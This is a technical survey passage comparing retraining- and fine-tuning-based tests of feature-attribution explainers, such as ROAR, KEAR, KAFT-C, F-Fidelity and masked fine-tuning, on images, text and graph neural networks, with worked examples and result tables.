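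The method may suit some explainers better than others. A gradient is a direction in which to move an input, whereas a Shapley score is a share of the output, and subtracting that share from a pixel has no obvious meaning. In line with this, plain gradients and SmoothGrad performed best on both images and tabular data. The diffusion model also adds three to four minutes for each altered version of CIFAR-10, and it may fail to remove traces that vary slowly across the image. Park and colleagues accept that removing pixels is reasonable if the aim is only to rank individual pixels, but maintain that it cannot distinguish between different orderings of the relevant ones.

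## Removal order, signed scores and fine-tuning in place of retraining

In the 2019 ROAR experiments, the basic explainers went from worse than random to slightly better than random when Hooker and colleagues squared the scores, which removes their signs. Cai and colleagues argue that the signs are a major reason ROAR's rankings contradict the theory behind these explainers. They propose a different removal order and replace most of the retraining with a small adjustment to the original network. Other researchers have also tried to avoid full retraining.

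### How evidence against a class becomes evidence for it

A signed score is negative if the feature counts against the predicted class. ROAR removes the features with the highest scores first, so strongly negative features stay in the data until the end, and a new network can learn to use them.

Suppose a dataset has ten classes with 100 photographs each. Stripes are visible on all 100 zebras, on 50 of the tigers, and nowhere else. Because stripes are stronger evidence for a zebra than for a tiger, an explainer may give them a positive score when the network predicts "zebra" and a negative one when it predicts "tiger". ROAR then removes the stripes from the zebras and leaves them on the tigers. Tigers go from a third of the striped animals to all of them, and the information that stripes provide about whether a photograph shows a tiger rises from 0.06 to 0.19 bits.

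Cai and colleagues present this increase as a theorem, but their proof relies on an approximation for small changes, and the increase does not always occur. For example, with only three classes, and stripes on every zebra and 10% of the tigers, the same removal lowers the information from 0.13 to 0.05 bits.

A feature can get a negative score even if it raises the network's output for the predicted class. Classifiers usually convert their outputs into probabilities that add up to one, so a feature that raises another class's output more can lower the probability of the predicted class. For example, suppose a tiger's orange fur gives outputs of 4 for tiger, 0 for zebra and 0 for horse, so the probability of a tiger is 96%. If stripes add 1 to the tiger output and 3 to the zebra output, that probability falls to 88%. The network still predicts a tiger, but the stripes get a negative score.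 Negative scores on the object itself therefore don't necessarily mean that the explainer is wrong.

The sign problem is closely related to the leak through the removal mask, because what the tester removes depends on the class. Filling the gaps inconspicuously would not solve the sign problem, because even if the zebras looked like plain white horses, the stripes left on the tigers would still reveal the class.

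### Three features and three removal orders

In a simpler invented dataset, half of the photographs show tigers and half show zebras. There are three features:

- colour, which is +1 for orange and −1 for white
- stripes, which are 1 in every photograph
- light, which is +1 for day and −1 for night, at random

The network computes 3 × colour − stripes and predicts "tiger" if the result is positive. It is always right. Measured from a baseline of zero, the correct scores for the predicted class are:

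| Prediction | Colour | Stripes | Light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger | +3 | −1 | 0 |
| Zebra | +3 | +1 | 0 |

A tester now sets two of the three features to zero in each photograph and trains a new network.

| Removal order | Left in tiger photographs | Left in zebra photographs | Accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score first (ROAR) | stripes | light | 100% |
| Highest absolute value first | light | light | 50% |
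| Lowest score first | colour | colour | 100% |
| Random | any one feature | any one feature | 67% |

Under ROAR, low accuracy is good, so the correct explanation does worse than random removal. It passes if the tester uses absolute values, or if the tester removes the lowest scores first, in which case high accuracy is good. ROAR would have given the right result after one removal, when only colour is missing and accuracy is 50%. Removing a second feature raises accuracy to 100%, because only the tigers still have stripes.

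Taking absolute values solves the sign problem but not the others. Song and colleagues mostly used squared scores, so signs cannot explain the advantage they found for blurry maps.

### Removing the least important features first

Cai and colleagues prefer the keep-and-retrain test, which removes the lowest-scored features first. They call it KEAR (KAR in Hooker and colleagues' paper). In their view, ROAR requires an explainer to find every feature relevant to the task, including those the network never learned to use. KEAR only tests whether the features the explainer ranks highest are useful.

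This helps when features are redundant. If a network uses one of two identical features, the correct explanation keeps that feature and accuracy stays high. But an explanation that keeps the unused copy gets the same result, so KEAR cannot show which one the network used. Leakage through the removal mask also improves an explanation's score.

Cai and colleagues define three further tests that start from the original network:

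- **KAFT** (keep and fine-tune) removes the lowest scores first and continues training the original network on altered copies of 20% of the training images.
- **KAFT-C** does the same with 10% of the training images, but it adjusts only the classification head, the last layer, which turns the network's internal features into class outputs.
- **|RAFT-C|** also adjusts only the last layer, but it removes the features with the largest absolute scores first. Lower accuracy is better.

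Freezing the other layers can distinguish between the two copies in the redundancy example. If the frozen layers do not use the second copy, a new last layer cannot recover it, so an explanation that keeps only this copy fails. KAFT-C therefore tests the original network more directly than KEAR does.

The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 with only the highest-ranked 10% of the pixels kept.

| Ranking | KEAR | KAFT | KAFT-C |
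|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 63.34% | 42.17% | 19.12% |
| Gradients | 72.58% | 46.35% | 19.81% |
| SmoothGrad | 83.45% | 62.52% | 23.89% |
| Integrated Gradients | 83.86% | 69.99% | 31.57% |

The order is the same in every column, although the gap between SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients under KEAR is smaller than the variation between runs. Overall accuracy falls sharply from left to right. Random pixels contain the same information in all three tests, so the fall from 63% to 19% shows how much of that information the less thoroughly trained networks fail to use.

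Cai and colleagues also suggest reading ROAR and KEAR together. If an explainer's positive scores mark the most useful pixels, the top tenth of its ranking should give higher accuracy than the bottom tenth. Integrated Gradients passes this test on all three of their small datasets, while plain gradients and SmoothGrad pass only on the MNIST handwritten digits.

### Results on ImageNet

For ImageNet, Cai and colleagues used only the two tests that adjust the last layer, applying them to a ResNet-50 and to Swin-T, a vision transformer. The models' accuracies on complete images are 76.13% and 81.47%, respectively. They also added three explainers. Gradient × Input multiplies each gradient by the pixel value, Expected Gradients averages Integrated Gradients over many baselines, and Smoothed Integrated Gradients adds noise along the path from the baseline to the image.

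The table gives accuracy in per cent with 40% of the pixels removed. The "area" columns give the area between the KAFT-C and |RAFT-C| curves across all nine removal levels, and a larger area is better.

| Ranking | ResNet-50: KAFT-C | ResNet-50: \|RAFT-C\| | ResNet-50: area | Swin-T: KAFT-C | Swin-T: \|RAFT-C\| | Swin-T: area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 43.27 | 43.27 | 0 | 51.62 | 51.62 | 0 |
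| Gradients | 36.37 | 32.74 | 2.84 | 49.65 | 54.43 | −5.02 |
| SmoothGrad | 33.99 | 22.64 | 9.58 | 43.77 | 29.82 | 14.43 |
| Gradient × Input | 46.20 | 29.21 | 13.04 | 55.90 | 53.51 | 2.14 |
| Integrated Gradients | 51.89 | 25.72 | 21.50 | 57.39 | 54.91 | 3.31 |
| Expected Gradients | 51.13 | 25.17 | 20.73 | 67.75 | 50.36 | 15.59 |
| Smoothed Integrated Gradients | 57.55 | 22.26 | 30.07 | 69.33 | 38.52 | 30.05 |

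Smoothed Integrated Gradients does best on both networks. However, a method can have a large area and still fail at a particular level. SmoothGrad has the third-largest area on Swin-T, but at this level the pixels it keeps are less useful than random ones.

Integrated Gradients does well on ResNet-50 but barely differs from random removal on Swin-T. Cai and colleagues suggest that the gradients may be close to zero along most of the path, or that the effects of different pixels may cancel out. In the function $f(x_1, x_2) = (x_1 - x_2)^2$, for example, Integrated Gradients gives both features a score of zero at (1, 1) with a baseline of (0, 0), although changing either one alone would change the output.

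Both explanations are possible, but they expose a weakness in the argument for the new tests. Cai and colleagues blamed ROAR when Integrated Gradients did badly under it, because theory had led them to expect a good result, but they blamed the explainer when it did badly under their own tests. Agreement with theory cannot validate a test if disagreement does not count against it. The smoothed explainers may also have an advantage if their maps are less scattered, which these experiments do not control for.

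Adjusting the last layer leaves much of the distribution shift in place. The ResNet-50 reached 12.98% accuracy after this adjustment with a random 90% of the pixels removed, far below the 63.53% that Hooker and colleagues reported after full retraining. The set-ups differ in some details, but the frozen layers evidently work poorly on heavily altered images.

### Fine-tuning once with random gaps

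All these tests train on images that an explainer has altered, so each explainer needs its own training run and the removal masks can leak the class. Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024), in *F-Fidelity*, fine-tune a copy of the network once, with random gaps, and use it for every explainer. The test has four steps:

1. Copy the original network and continue training it on inputs with a random fraction of the features removed, up to a limit $\beta$. The default is 10%.
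2. Compute the explanation of each test input and select its $s$ highest-ranked features.
3. Remove a random half of the selected features, or fewer if half would exceed the limit.
4. Repeat the random removal 50 times and measure how far the average accuracy of the fine-tuned copy falls.

For an input with $n$ features, step 3 removes a fraction

$$\alpha^+ = \min\left(0.5,\ \frac{\beta n}{s}\right)$$

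of the selected ones. In an image with 1,000 pixels and a limit of 10%, an explanation of 100 pixels loses 50 of them. An explanation of 400 pixels would lose 200, but the limit reduces this to 100. The network therefore never meets more gaps than it did in training. A second score applies the same procedure to the features outside the explanation, and here a small fall is better.

After fine-tuning, a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes, lost almost no accuracy when pixels were removed at random. With 10% of the pixels removed, the original network's accuracy fell from 73.23% to 41.81%, while the fine-tuned copy still had 72.97%.

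To check the test itself, Zheng and colleagues added increasing amounts of noise to an explainer's scores. They assumed that noisier explanations are worse, which gave them a known order from best to worst. The table shows the rank correlation between this order and each test's ranking when the most important pixels are removed first. Signs are set so that 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse.

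| Dataset and explainer | Deletion test | ROAR | Limited random removal, no fine-tuning | F-Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, SmoothGrad-Squared | 0.68 | 0.66 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-100, Grad-CAM | −0.81 | −0.99 | −0.20 | 0.60 |
| Tiny ImageNet, SmoothGrad-Squared | 0.69 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Tiny ImageNet, Grad-CAM | 0.97 | −0.63 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

ROAR ranked the noisy versions of Grad-CAM almost exactly backwards on CIFAR-100. The signs of the scores cannot be the reason, because both explainers here give only positive scores. F-Fidelity did best, but in three of the four cases removing fewer pixels at random was enough for this result, and fine-tuning made no difference to the ranking.

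When the least important pixels were removed first, every test in the table, including ROAR, produced the correct order. This independently supports the removal order that Cai and colleagues recommend, at least for images. On boiler sensor data, with the least important features removed first, ROAR's correlation with the correct order was only 0.36, compared with 0.86 for F-Fidelity.

Comparing a test's results with the known order shows only whether the test can detect damage to one explainer, which is easier than deciding between two different explainers that both seem reasonable.

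F-Fidelity also tests a fine-tuned copy of the network. As the limit $\beta$ rises, the copy handles incomplete inputs better, but its predictions match the original's less often. Zheng and colleagues chose 10% as a compromise. They found that Grad-CAM maps looked similar before and after fine-tuning, but this is weak evidence that the two networks rely on the same pixels. Fine-tuning can also change accuracy on complete inputs, which fell from 50.25% to 46.91% for a vision transformer on CIFAR-100.

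The need for fine-tuning depends on the data. On SST2, a set of sentences from film reviews, removing 10% of the words lowered the accuracy of one ordinary network by less than three points, and the plain deletion test ranked the noisy explanations correctly. Zheng and colleagues recommend measuring this drop in accuracy first and using the plain deletion test if the drop is small.

### Models trained to accept missing words

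A developer who plans for the test in advance can avoid using a copy. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, a later paper by the lead author of Recursive ROAR, includes the gaps in the training of the model that people will use. The method has three steps:

1. Fine-tune a language model with a random share of the words hidden in half of each batch.
2. Check whether the model treats texts with hidden words as familiar. A statistical test compares its internal activations on these texts with those on validation texts with randomly hidden words.
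3. Run Recursive ROAR without the retraining, hiding another 10% of the words each time and recomputing the scores.

Step 2 matters because training hides words at random, whereas an explainer selects which words to hide systematically. The test found no consistent problem in models trained with random hiding, except on a few datasets when every word was hidden. The test can detect inputs that are unfamiliar to the model, but a negative result does not prove that the inputs are familiar.

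The method worked with RoBERTa on 16 datasets. Training needed roughly twice as many passes through the data, and on two artificial question-answering tasks some runs of the larger model failed to converge.

The next table shows SST2 results on the Recursive ROAR scale, where zero means no better than random. "Leave-one-out" hides one word at a time and scores it by the change in the output.

| Explainer | Recursive ROAR, absolute scores | Masked fine-tuning, absolute scores | Masked fine-tuning, signed scores |
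|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 26.1% | 40.4% | – |
| Gradient × Input | 18.6% | 23.5% | −12.2% |
| Integrated Gradients | 32.9% | 45.3% | 105.6% |
| Leave-one-out | – | 54.9% | 171.3% |

Signed scores do much better here for the last two explainers, the opposite of what happens under ROAR. If a tester hides the words that support "positive" and leaves those that support "negative", a fixed model switches to the wrong answer, which is also how scores can exceed 100%. But a retrained model learns what the remaining words now indicate, so whether to use signed scores depends on whether the model can adapt.

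The two tests use differently trained models, so the higher values compared with Recursive ROAR are not evidence that the new test is more accurate. Leave-one-out scores well partly because it works by hiding words, as the test does.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines importance scores as faithful only if they predict the effects of changing the input and the model was trained on such changes or explicitly regularised for them. By this definition, a deletion test on an ordinary model cannot establish faithfulness.

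### Comparing the costs

The tests differ in how much they train, how many explanations they need and which network they examine.

| Test | Training | Explanations needed | Network tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROAR, KEAR | a new network for each explainer and removal level | all training and test inputs | the new networks |
| KAFT-C, \|RAFT-C\| | a new last layer for each explainer and removal level | 10% of the training inputs, plus test inputs | the original with a new last layer |
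| F-Fidelity | one fine-tuned copy | test inputs only | the copy |
| Masked fine-tuning | included in the model's own training | test inputs, recomputed after each removal | the model in use |

ROAD needs no training at all, and GInX-Eval, a version of ROAR for graphs, also uses fine-tuning.

Cai and colleagues say KAFT-C is 100 times as fast as KEAR, because it trains on a tenth of the data for a tenth as many passes. The number of training explanations falls only tenfold, which matters when the explainer is slow.

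Zheng and colleagues compared two explainers on Tiny ImageNet, which took 4,026 seconds with F-Fidelity and 7,378 seconds with ROAR. Fine-tuning for F-Fidelity took 2,925 seconds, about as long as training one ROAR network, because it ran for the same 100 passes through the data. F-Fidelity is faster because it fine-tunes only once, while ROAR retrains for each explainer. Each further explainer adds about 550 seconds with F-Fidelity and about 3,700 with ROAR, so ten explainers would take roughly 8,400 and 37,000 seconds. The ROAR figure includes only one retrained network per explainer, and a full curve needs one for every removal level.

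With masked fine-tuning, computing the scores can take much longer than testing them. One evaluation run of the smaller RoBERTa model on all 16 datasets took 38 minutes, not counting the time to compute the scores. Computing leave-one-out scores for the IMDB film reviews alone took 25 hours.

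## The retraining test on graphs

Since 2021, several groups have adapted the retraining test to graph neural networks. Removing part of a graph can also change which nodes exchange messages, whereas greying out pixels leaves an image's grid intact. The groups differed in what they removed and how, which partly explains why they rate the same explainers differently.

### What removal means in a graph

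A tester can set a node's features to a constant, delete edges, or delete whole nodes. In an invented network, each node averages its own value with those of its neighbours. One node has the value 1 and three neighbours with values 1, 1 and 5, so its average is 2. The table shows several ways to remove the neighbour with the value 5.

| Treatment | New average | Other effects |
|---|---|---|
| Set the neighbour's value to a constant, here 2 | 5/4 = 1.25 | It still passes on messages from other nodes in later layers |
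| Block its message but keep the edge | 3/4 = 0.75 | Every node keeps its number of links |
| Delete the edge | 3/3 = 1 | The neighbour also loses a link |
| Delete the neighbour | 3/3 = 1 | All its other links disappear too |

When a network averages messages, deleting an edge lowers the node's degree (its number of links), so the remaining messages count for more. The same happens in Kipf and Welling's network, where the matrix $\hat{A}$ depends on the degrees. A graph isomorphism network (GIN) sums messages, so blocking a message and deleting the edge give the node the same result. *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?* (2026) treats blocking and deletion as separate interventions and scores the same GNNExplainer ranking under both.

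Deletion can also split a graph into pieces or produce one unlike any in the training data. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounding to Explanation Evaluation in Graph Neural Networks*, note that deleting a bond can create a molecule that breaks the rules of chemistry. In their example, a network correctly classified a graph by a small pattern of nodes attached to it, called a "house". Given the house alone, the network assigned the correct class a probability of 0.21, compared with 0.70 when given a less informative part of the graph, so a test without retraining would rank the worse explanation higher.

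The test also depends on whether the task is graph classification or node classification. In graph classification, every graph has its own label, such as whether a molecule causes mutations, so a tester can delete different edges from each graph, just as ROAR replaces different pixels in each image. In node classification, there is often only one graph, as with Cora. An edge may be crucial for one paper's prediction and irrelevant to another's, but deleting it changes the graph for both. The tester must either combine many nodes' explanations to choose one set of edges to delete, or leave the graph intact and exclude nodes from the training loss.

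### One set of words for a whole graph

Funke, Khosla and colleagues (2021), in *ZORRO*, explained a graph convolutional network's prediction for every training paper in Cora and summed each word's scores across the papers. They then removed all but the $k$ highest-scoring words from every paper and retrained the network on the same papers. They call this ROAR, but it is the reverse test, in which higher accuracy indicates better explanations. Since all papers lose the same words, the network cannot infer a paper's class from which words were removed.

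Their own explainer, Zorro, searches for a small set of nodes and features that preserves a prediction when random values replace everything else. Retraining on its top 10 words gave an accuracy of 0.72, compared with 0.79 for all 1,433, and the top 100 words came within 0.01 of the full result. The graph helps because a paper that contains none of the ten words may be linked to papers that do.

Gradients did better than GNNExplainer, which did poorly. Funke and colleagues suspect that GNNExplainer spreads its scores over too many words, and their measurements support this. They measure the spread by entropy, which can be at most $\ln 1433 \approx 7.27$ for 1,433 words. GNNExplainer's average on Cora was 7.27, so it gave nearly every word the same score, and the choice of top words depended on tiny differences.

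Without retraining, the order was reversed. When given only the explanation, the original network repeated its prediction in 89% of cases for GNNExplainer and 26% for gradients. This test also used the nodes the explainers chose, which the retraining test ignored. An explainer can evidently find words that are informative across Cora without identifying enough of the input to reproduce an individual prediction.

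### Deleting edges and fine-tuning

Amara, El-Assady and Ying (2023) applied the test to graph classification in *GInX-Eval*. They deleted between 10% and 90% of the edges, highest-ranked first, from the training and test graphs of six datasets. At each level, they fine-tuned the original network on the altered training graphs and measured its accuracy on the altered test graphs. Fine-tuning could run for up to 200 passes through the data, the same number as the original training, so the network had ample time to learn something new.

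They checked the procedure on 2,000 artificial graphs in which the important edges are known. Each graph has a random base of 80 nodes with either houses or grids attached, and the attached pattern determines the class. The true ranking puts the edges of these patterns first, and the inverted ranking puts them last.

| Ranking | Accuracy with fine-tuning | Accuracy without fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
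| True | falls sharply after 10% removal | falls |
| Random | starts to fall after 20% removal | falls |
| Inverted | does not fall | falls |

The patterns contain about 6.5% of the edges, so following the true ranking removes all of these edges in the first step, while following the inverted ranking can leave them in place even when 90% of all edges are removed. Only the test with fine-tuning shows that removing edges in the inverted order is harmless. This agrees with what Hooker and colleagues found on their artificial data.

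On the other datasets, the test separated good and bad rankings less well. Random removal lowered accuracy about as much as removing the accepted ground-truth edges, except on Benzene, where the task is to detect benzene rings. Amara and colleagues suggest that informative edges are correlated with one another and with other edges. In their MUTAG dataset of molecules, for example, deleting a random half of the edges lowered accuracy only from about 91% to 85%.

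They conclude that several explainers, including Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients, are no better than random. But where even the ground truth barely beats random removal, an explainer's failure to beat random removal is weak evidence against it. Comparisons at high removal levels are especially unreliable because some explainers score only a few edges and leave the rest tied at zero, so the removal order is arbitrary once the scored edges are gone. Amara and colleagues therefore compared explainers at 10% to 30% removal, close to the size of the ground-truth explanations. At these levels, GNNExplainer did about as well as the random and ground-truth rankings. Gradient-based methods did worst, except on Benzene.

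A second score, EdgeRank, rewards explainers that put the most informative edges first. With $G(t)$ as the error rate after removing a fraction $t$ of the edges,

$$\text{EdgeRank} = \sum_{t=0,\,0.1,\,\ldots,\,0.8} (1-t)\,\big(G(t+0.1) - G(t)\big).$$

An error rate increase of 0.4 in the first step adds 0.4 to the score, while the same increase between 50% and 60% removal adds only 0.2. Redundancy distorts this score too, because it delays the increase.

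The researchers also tried setting edge weights to zero instead of deleting the edges. Removing 90% of the edges in MUTAG under the true ranking then lowered accuracy by 10 points. With deletion, the fall was 18 or 28 points (the paper gives both figures). The reason lies in how their networks use edge weights. In one type of layer, the message from node $j$ to node $i$ is

$$m_{ij} = \max\big(0,\; x_j + \mathrm{Lin}(w_{ij})\big),$$

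where $x_j$ is the representation of node $j$ and $\mathrm{Lin}$ is a learned linear function of the edge weight $w_{ij}$. When the weight is zero, $x_j$ still gets through. Setting the weight to zero therefore marks the edge without removing it, although it would block the message in a network that multiplies messages by their weights.

Amara and colleagues say that fine-tuning also makes the test suitable for models accessible only through an API, but this works only if the provider allows fine-tuning. Zheng and colleagues, in their 2023 paper on graphs, rule out retraining because the tester usually has only black-box access to the network. *RAW-Explainer* (2025), a method for predicting missing links in knowledge graphs, uses a separate evaluation network instead. The paper reports that this network stays more accurate than the original when edges are removed at random, but it may not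 rely on the same edges as the original.

### Training on part of a graph and testing on all of it

Rezaei, Dizaji and colleagues (2024), in *On Discprecncies between Perturbation Evaluations of Graph Neural Network Attributions*, trained new networks from random starting weights. One version of their test trains only on the most important edges, and the other only on the least important. Both measure accuracy on complete graphs, because the researchers wanted the same test data at every removal level and worried that the shape of an altered test graph could reveal its class, much as a removal mask can in an image.

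This set-up creates a distribution shift between training and test graphs. If a network trained on a few edges classifies complete graphs well, those edges must be informative. Low accuracy is ambiguous, because the edges may be uninformative or the network may have failed to generalize to complete graphs. Rezaei and colleagues therefore draw conclusions only from high accuracy.

They also found that deleting edges can leave most of the information intact. A node that has lost all its edges still has features, and a graph classifier includes them when it combines the nodes into one prediction. With very few edges left in the training graphs, accuracy was 65% on MUTAG and 85% on ENZYME, a dataset of enzymes. After the researchers deleted the isolated nodes as well, accuracy fell to 17% and 65%. MUTAG has only two classes, so 17% is far below what guessing would achieve. Missing information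 alone would not make a network wrong so often, which suggests that the shift to complete molecules caused much of the fall. On two datasets without node features, deleting isolated nodes made little difference.

The study tested four explainers on five datasets, using GIN and a graph convolutional network. GNNExplainer performed close to random in most settings. PGExplainer, which trains a separate network to score edges, had the most varied results. On artificial graphs containing either a cycle or a house-shaped pattern, it found both patterns for the convolutional network but missed one of them for GIN. When the researchers added a third class with triangles, PGExplainer did no better than random for the convolutional network.

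The Grad-CAM results show why both versions of the test are necessary. For the convolutional network, Grad-CAM marked only one of the two patterns. New networks still did well when trained on the edges it ranked most important, because with only two classes a network can recognise one pattern and assign every other graph to the other class. They also did well when trained on the edges it ranked least important, which still contained the other pattern.

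In another experiment, the researchers used Grad-CAM's explanations of a GIN to train both types of network. The convolutional network reached much higher accuracy than the GIN, particularly with 30% of the edges. The edges Grad-CAM selected were thus more useful to the convolutional network than to the GIN, whose predictions they were meant to explain.

Rezaei and colleagues conclude that the test cannot serve as a general benchmark, because the ranking of the explainers changes with the dataset, the network and the share of edges. They recommend fixing all three before comparing explainers, and then counting one explainer as better than another only if its top $x$% of edges give higher accuracy and the remaining $(100-x)$% give lower accuracy.

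Kosan, Verma and colleagues (2023), in *GNNX-BENCH*, also retrained networks on the explanations alone and on the rest of each graph with the explanation removed. They divided each accuracy by that of a network trained on complete graphs. Networks trained on the explanations alone could not fully match the original performance, while those trained on the rest often came close. GNNExplainer also gave different explanations when run again on the same network. On a dataset of film collaborations, where two runs each selected 10 edges, only about 18% of the edges selected in either run were selected in both. The quality of the explanations remained stable, which Kosan and colleagues take as a sign that many different explanations work about equally well. If so, a new network trained without one of them can still learn from many others.

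### Scoring explanations on shifted data

The largest experiment of this kind does not use deletion. In *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Zhang, Betala and Agarwal (2026) assume that each graph has a causal part, which determines its label in any dataset, and a spurious part, whose relation to the label can change. A network that relies on the causal part should remain accurate when the data shift, so if an explanation identifies the causal part, training a network to rely on that explanation should improve accuracy on shifted data.

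The test has five steps:

1. Train ordinary networks and compute an explainer's scores for the nodes of each graph.
2. Select the top 30% of nodes in each graph and find the connected pattern that occurs most often among them.
3. Mark every node that belongs to an occurrence of this pattern as important and all others as irrelevant.
4. Train new networks with a penalty for relying on irrelevant nodes.
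5. Compare their accuracy on shifted data with that of networks trained without the penalty.

Zhang and colleagues describe this as learning from explanatory subgraphs, but the new networks still receive complete graphs. The explanation enters only through the loss, which for one graph is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_c y_c \log \hat{y}_c \;+\; \lambda \sum_v \Big(a_v \sum_c \nabla_v \log \hat{y}_c\Big)^2 .$$

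The first term is the usual classification loss, where $y_c$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 otherwise, and $\hat{y}_c$ is the predicted probability of class $c$. In the second term, $a_v$ is 1 for irrelevant nodes and 0 for important ones, and $\nabla_v$ is the gradient with respect to the features of node $v$. The constant $\lambda$, between 0.1 and 0.3 in the experiments, sets the strength of the penalty.

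The penalty leaves degrees and connections unchanged, which avoids the side effects of deletion. But it does not guarantee that a node has no effect on the network's output, since gradients miss effects where the output has levelled off. With two classes, the inner sum also equals $(1-2p)$ times the gradient of the log-odds, where $p$ is the predicted probability of one class, so the penalty disappears when $p = 1/2$.

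The Explanation-Generalization Score is the relative gain in accuracy on shifted data:

$$\mathrm{EGS} = \frac{A_{\text{guided}} - A_{\text{ordinary}}}{A_{\text{ordinary}}} \times 100\%.$$

If guidance raises accuracy from 70% to 77%, the score is 10.

The experiments used two sets of molecules and two artificial datasets of 750 graphs each, with triangles or pentagons as the causal pattern. In the artificial data, each negative graph is a positive graph with one edge removed from every triangle or pentagon. The researchers split each dataset into four groups by a property such as molecular weight or the number of patterns, trained on one group and tested on the others.

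The total of 11,200 counts trained networks. The molecular datasets have 16 groups each (four properties with four groups) and the artificial ones have 12. With five training runs per group, ten kinds of guidance (none, ground truth and eight explainers) and four types of network, this gives

$$(2 \times 16 \times 5 + 2 \times 12 \times 5) \times 10 \times 4 = 11{,}200.$$

The number of explanations under test is much smaller, since each explainer contributes one pattern per group, or 56 in all.

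Zhang and colleagues first checked whether guidance from the ground truth helps. The table shows some of the scores for graph attention networks, which learn how much weight to give each neighbour.

| Dataset and property | Lowest group | Second | Third | Highest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triangles, number of patterns | 3.59 | 3.41 | 3.06 | 10.58 |
| Pentagons, number of patterns | 1.42 | 3.35 | 4.55 | 7.76 |
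| Fluoride carbonyl molecules, weight | 0.49 | 0.70 | 3.27 | 5.04 |
| MUTAG, weight | 10.35 | 5.95 | 2.73 | 7.22 |
| MUTAG, rotatable bonds | 3.97 | 4.62 | 3.72 | 0.01 |

All the scores are positive, but each is the highest of three results, one for each remaining group. If guidance had no effect and the three results were independent, with gains and losses equally likely, the highest would still be positive seven times out of eight, so a small positive score is weak evidence that guidance helps. For GIN on the fluoride carbonyl molecules, two scores were negative even with ground-truth guidance, so guidance must have lowered accuracy on all three shifted groups.

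The comparison of explainers is also affected by how the test converts their scores into a pattern. On the triangle data, many explainers scored exactly zero because their most common pattern was a path of three nodes, which occurs almost everywhere in these graphs. Step 3 therefore marked every node as important, so the penalty disappeared and the "guided" network was the same as the ordinary one. The explainers' original scores may have been better than these zeros suggest.

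On MUTAG, with groups based on molecular weight, most explainers scored above zero but well below the ground truth. Input × Gradient scored below zero in two groups. Part of the gap comes from the design of the comparison, because the ground truth for MUTAG includes ten chemical structures, while each explainer can contribute only one pattern per group. The researchers also removed all molecules whose label disagreed with the presence of these structures, so the ground truth predicted the label perfectly.

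Even without these problems, the score would measure whether the marked features help predict the label, rather than whether the model uses them. Suppose most mutagenic molecules in the training data happen to contain chlorine, and a network has learned to rely on it. A faithful explainer marks the chlorine atoms. Guiding a new network towards chlorine would then lower its accuracy on molecules that don't follow this pattern, so the faithful explanation would get a negative score. Zhang and colleagues accept this, since they want explanations to identify the causes of a chemical property and criticise fidelity measures for checking only agreement with the model.

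### Why the studies disagree

Three of the studies rate both GNNExplainer and gradient-based methods after retraining or fine-tuning.

| Study | Task and treatment | GNNExplainer | Gradient-based methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funke and colleagues | node classification, top words kept | poor | better than GNNExplainer |
| Amara and colleagues | graph classification, top edges deleted | close to random and to the ground truth | mostly worse than random |
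| Rezaei and colleagues | graph classification, training on top or bottom edges | close to random | Grad-CAM fairly stable |

The two studies of graph classification both found GNNExplainer close to random, but Amara and colleagues count this as a good result because the ground truth was close to random too. The studies may disagree about Grad-CAM partly because an explainer that marks one of two informative patterns does well when the test keeps its top edges and badly when the test deletes them.

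The datasets also differ, even when they share a name. Rezaei and colleagues use "MUTAG" for 188 molecules, Amara and colleagues for 2,951 and Zhang and colleagues for 4,592. Rezaei and colleagues also found that the ranking of explainers can change with the share of edges removed.

Only Funke and colleagues retrained networks for node classification, and they removed words but kept every node and edge. None of these retraining experiments tests whether an explainer has found the right neighbouring nodes in a single, partly labelled graph such as Cora.

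## Excluding important nodes from the training loss

In a single graph such as Cora, deleting a node to test one explanation also changes the messages that many other predictions depend on. The loss-exclusion test leaves the graph unchanged and instead removes the supposedly important nodes from the training mask, then trains a new network on the remaining labels.

### The procedure

The test has six steps:

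1. Train a GNN on all the labelled training nodes and record its accuracy on a fixed set of test nodes.
2. Run the explainer and give every node one score, for example the sum of its scores over the explanations of all test predictions.
3. Take the highest-ranked nodes, the set $S$, out of the training mask.
4. Train a new network from random starting weights on the complete graph, counting errors only on the labelled nodes that remain.
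5. Measure its accuracy on the same test nodes.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 with randomly chosen labelled nodes in place of $S$, and repeat every training run with other starting weights.

With $T$ for the labelled training nodes, the semi-supervised loss changes from

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{i \in T} \log p_i(y_i;\theta)
\quad\text{to}\quad
\mathcal{L}_{-S}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{|T \setminus S|}\sum_{i \in T \setminus S} \log p_i(y_i;\theta).$$

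Here $T \setminus S$ means the nodes in $T$ that are not in $S$, and $p_i$ is again the probability of the correct class, which depends on the weights $\theta$. Both formulas compute these probabilities from the same graph. In the earlier example, two labelled nodes contributed 0.223 and 0.693 to the loss. Excluding the second leaves a loss of 0.223, and training no longer pushes up the probability of that node's correct class.

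If $\hat\theta_{-S}$ are the new weights and $R$ is a random set of labelled nodes, the explainer beats the random baseline when

$$\mathrm{Acc}(\hat\theta_{-S}) < \text{average of } \mathrm{Acc}(\hat\theta_{-R}).$$

For a fair comparison, $R$ must contain as many labelled nodes as $S$ does, and only a small fraction of the nodes in $S$ may be labelled. Only 140 of Cora's 2,708 papers are in the standard training mask. If an explainer's top 100 papers were spread evenly over the graph, about five would have a label to withhold.

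*Accesing the Fairness Level of the Training Set* (Ko, 2022) gives pseudocode for a version that removes one node at a time from the training mask, retrains and compares accuracy. Cora has 140 training nodes, so one pass over them requires training 140 new networks. Ko was looking for harmful nodes and called a node influential if accuracy rose or stayed the same without it.

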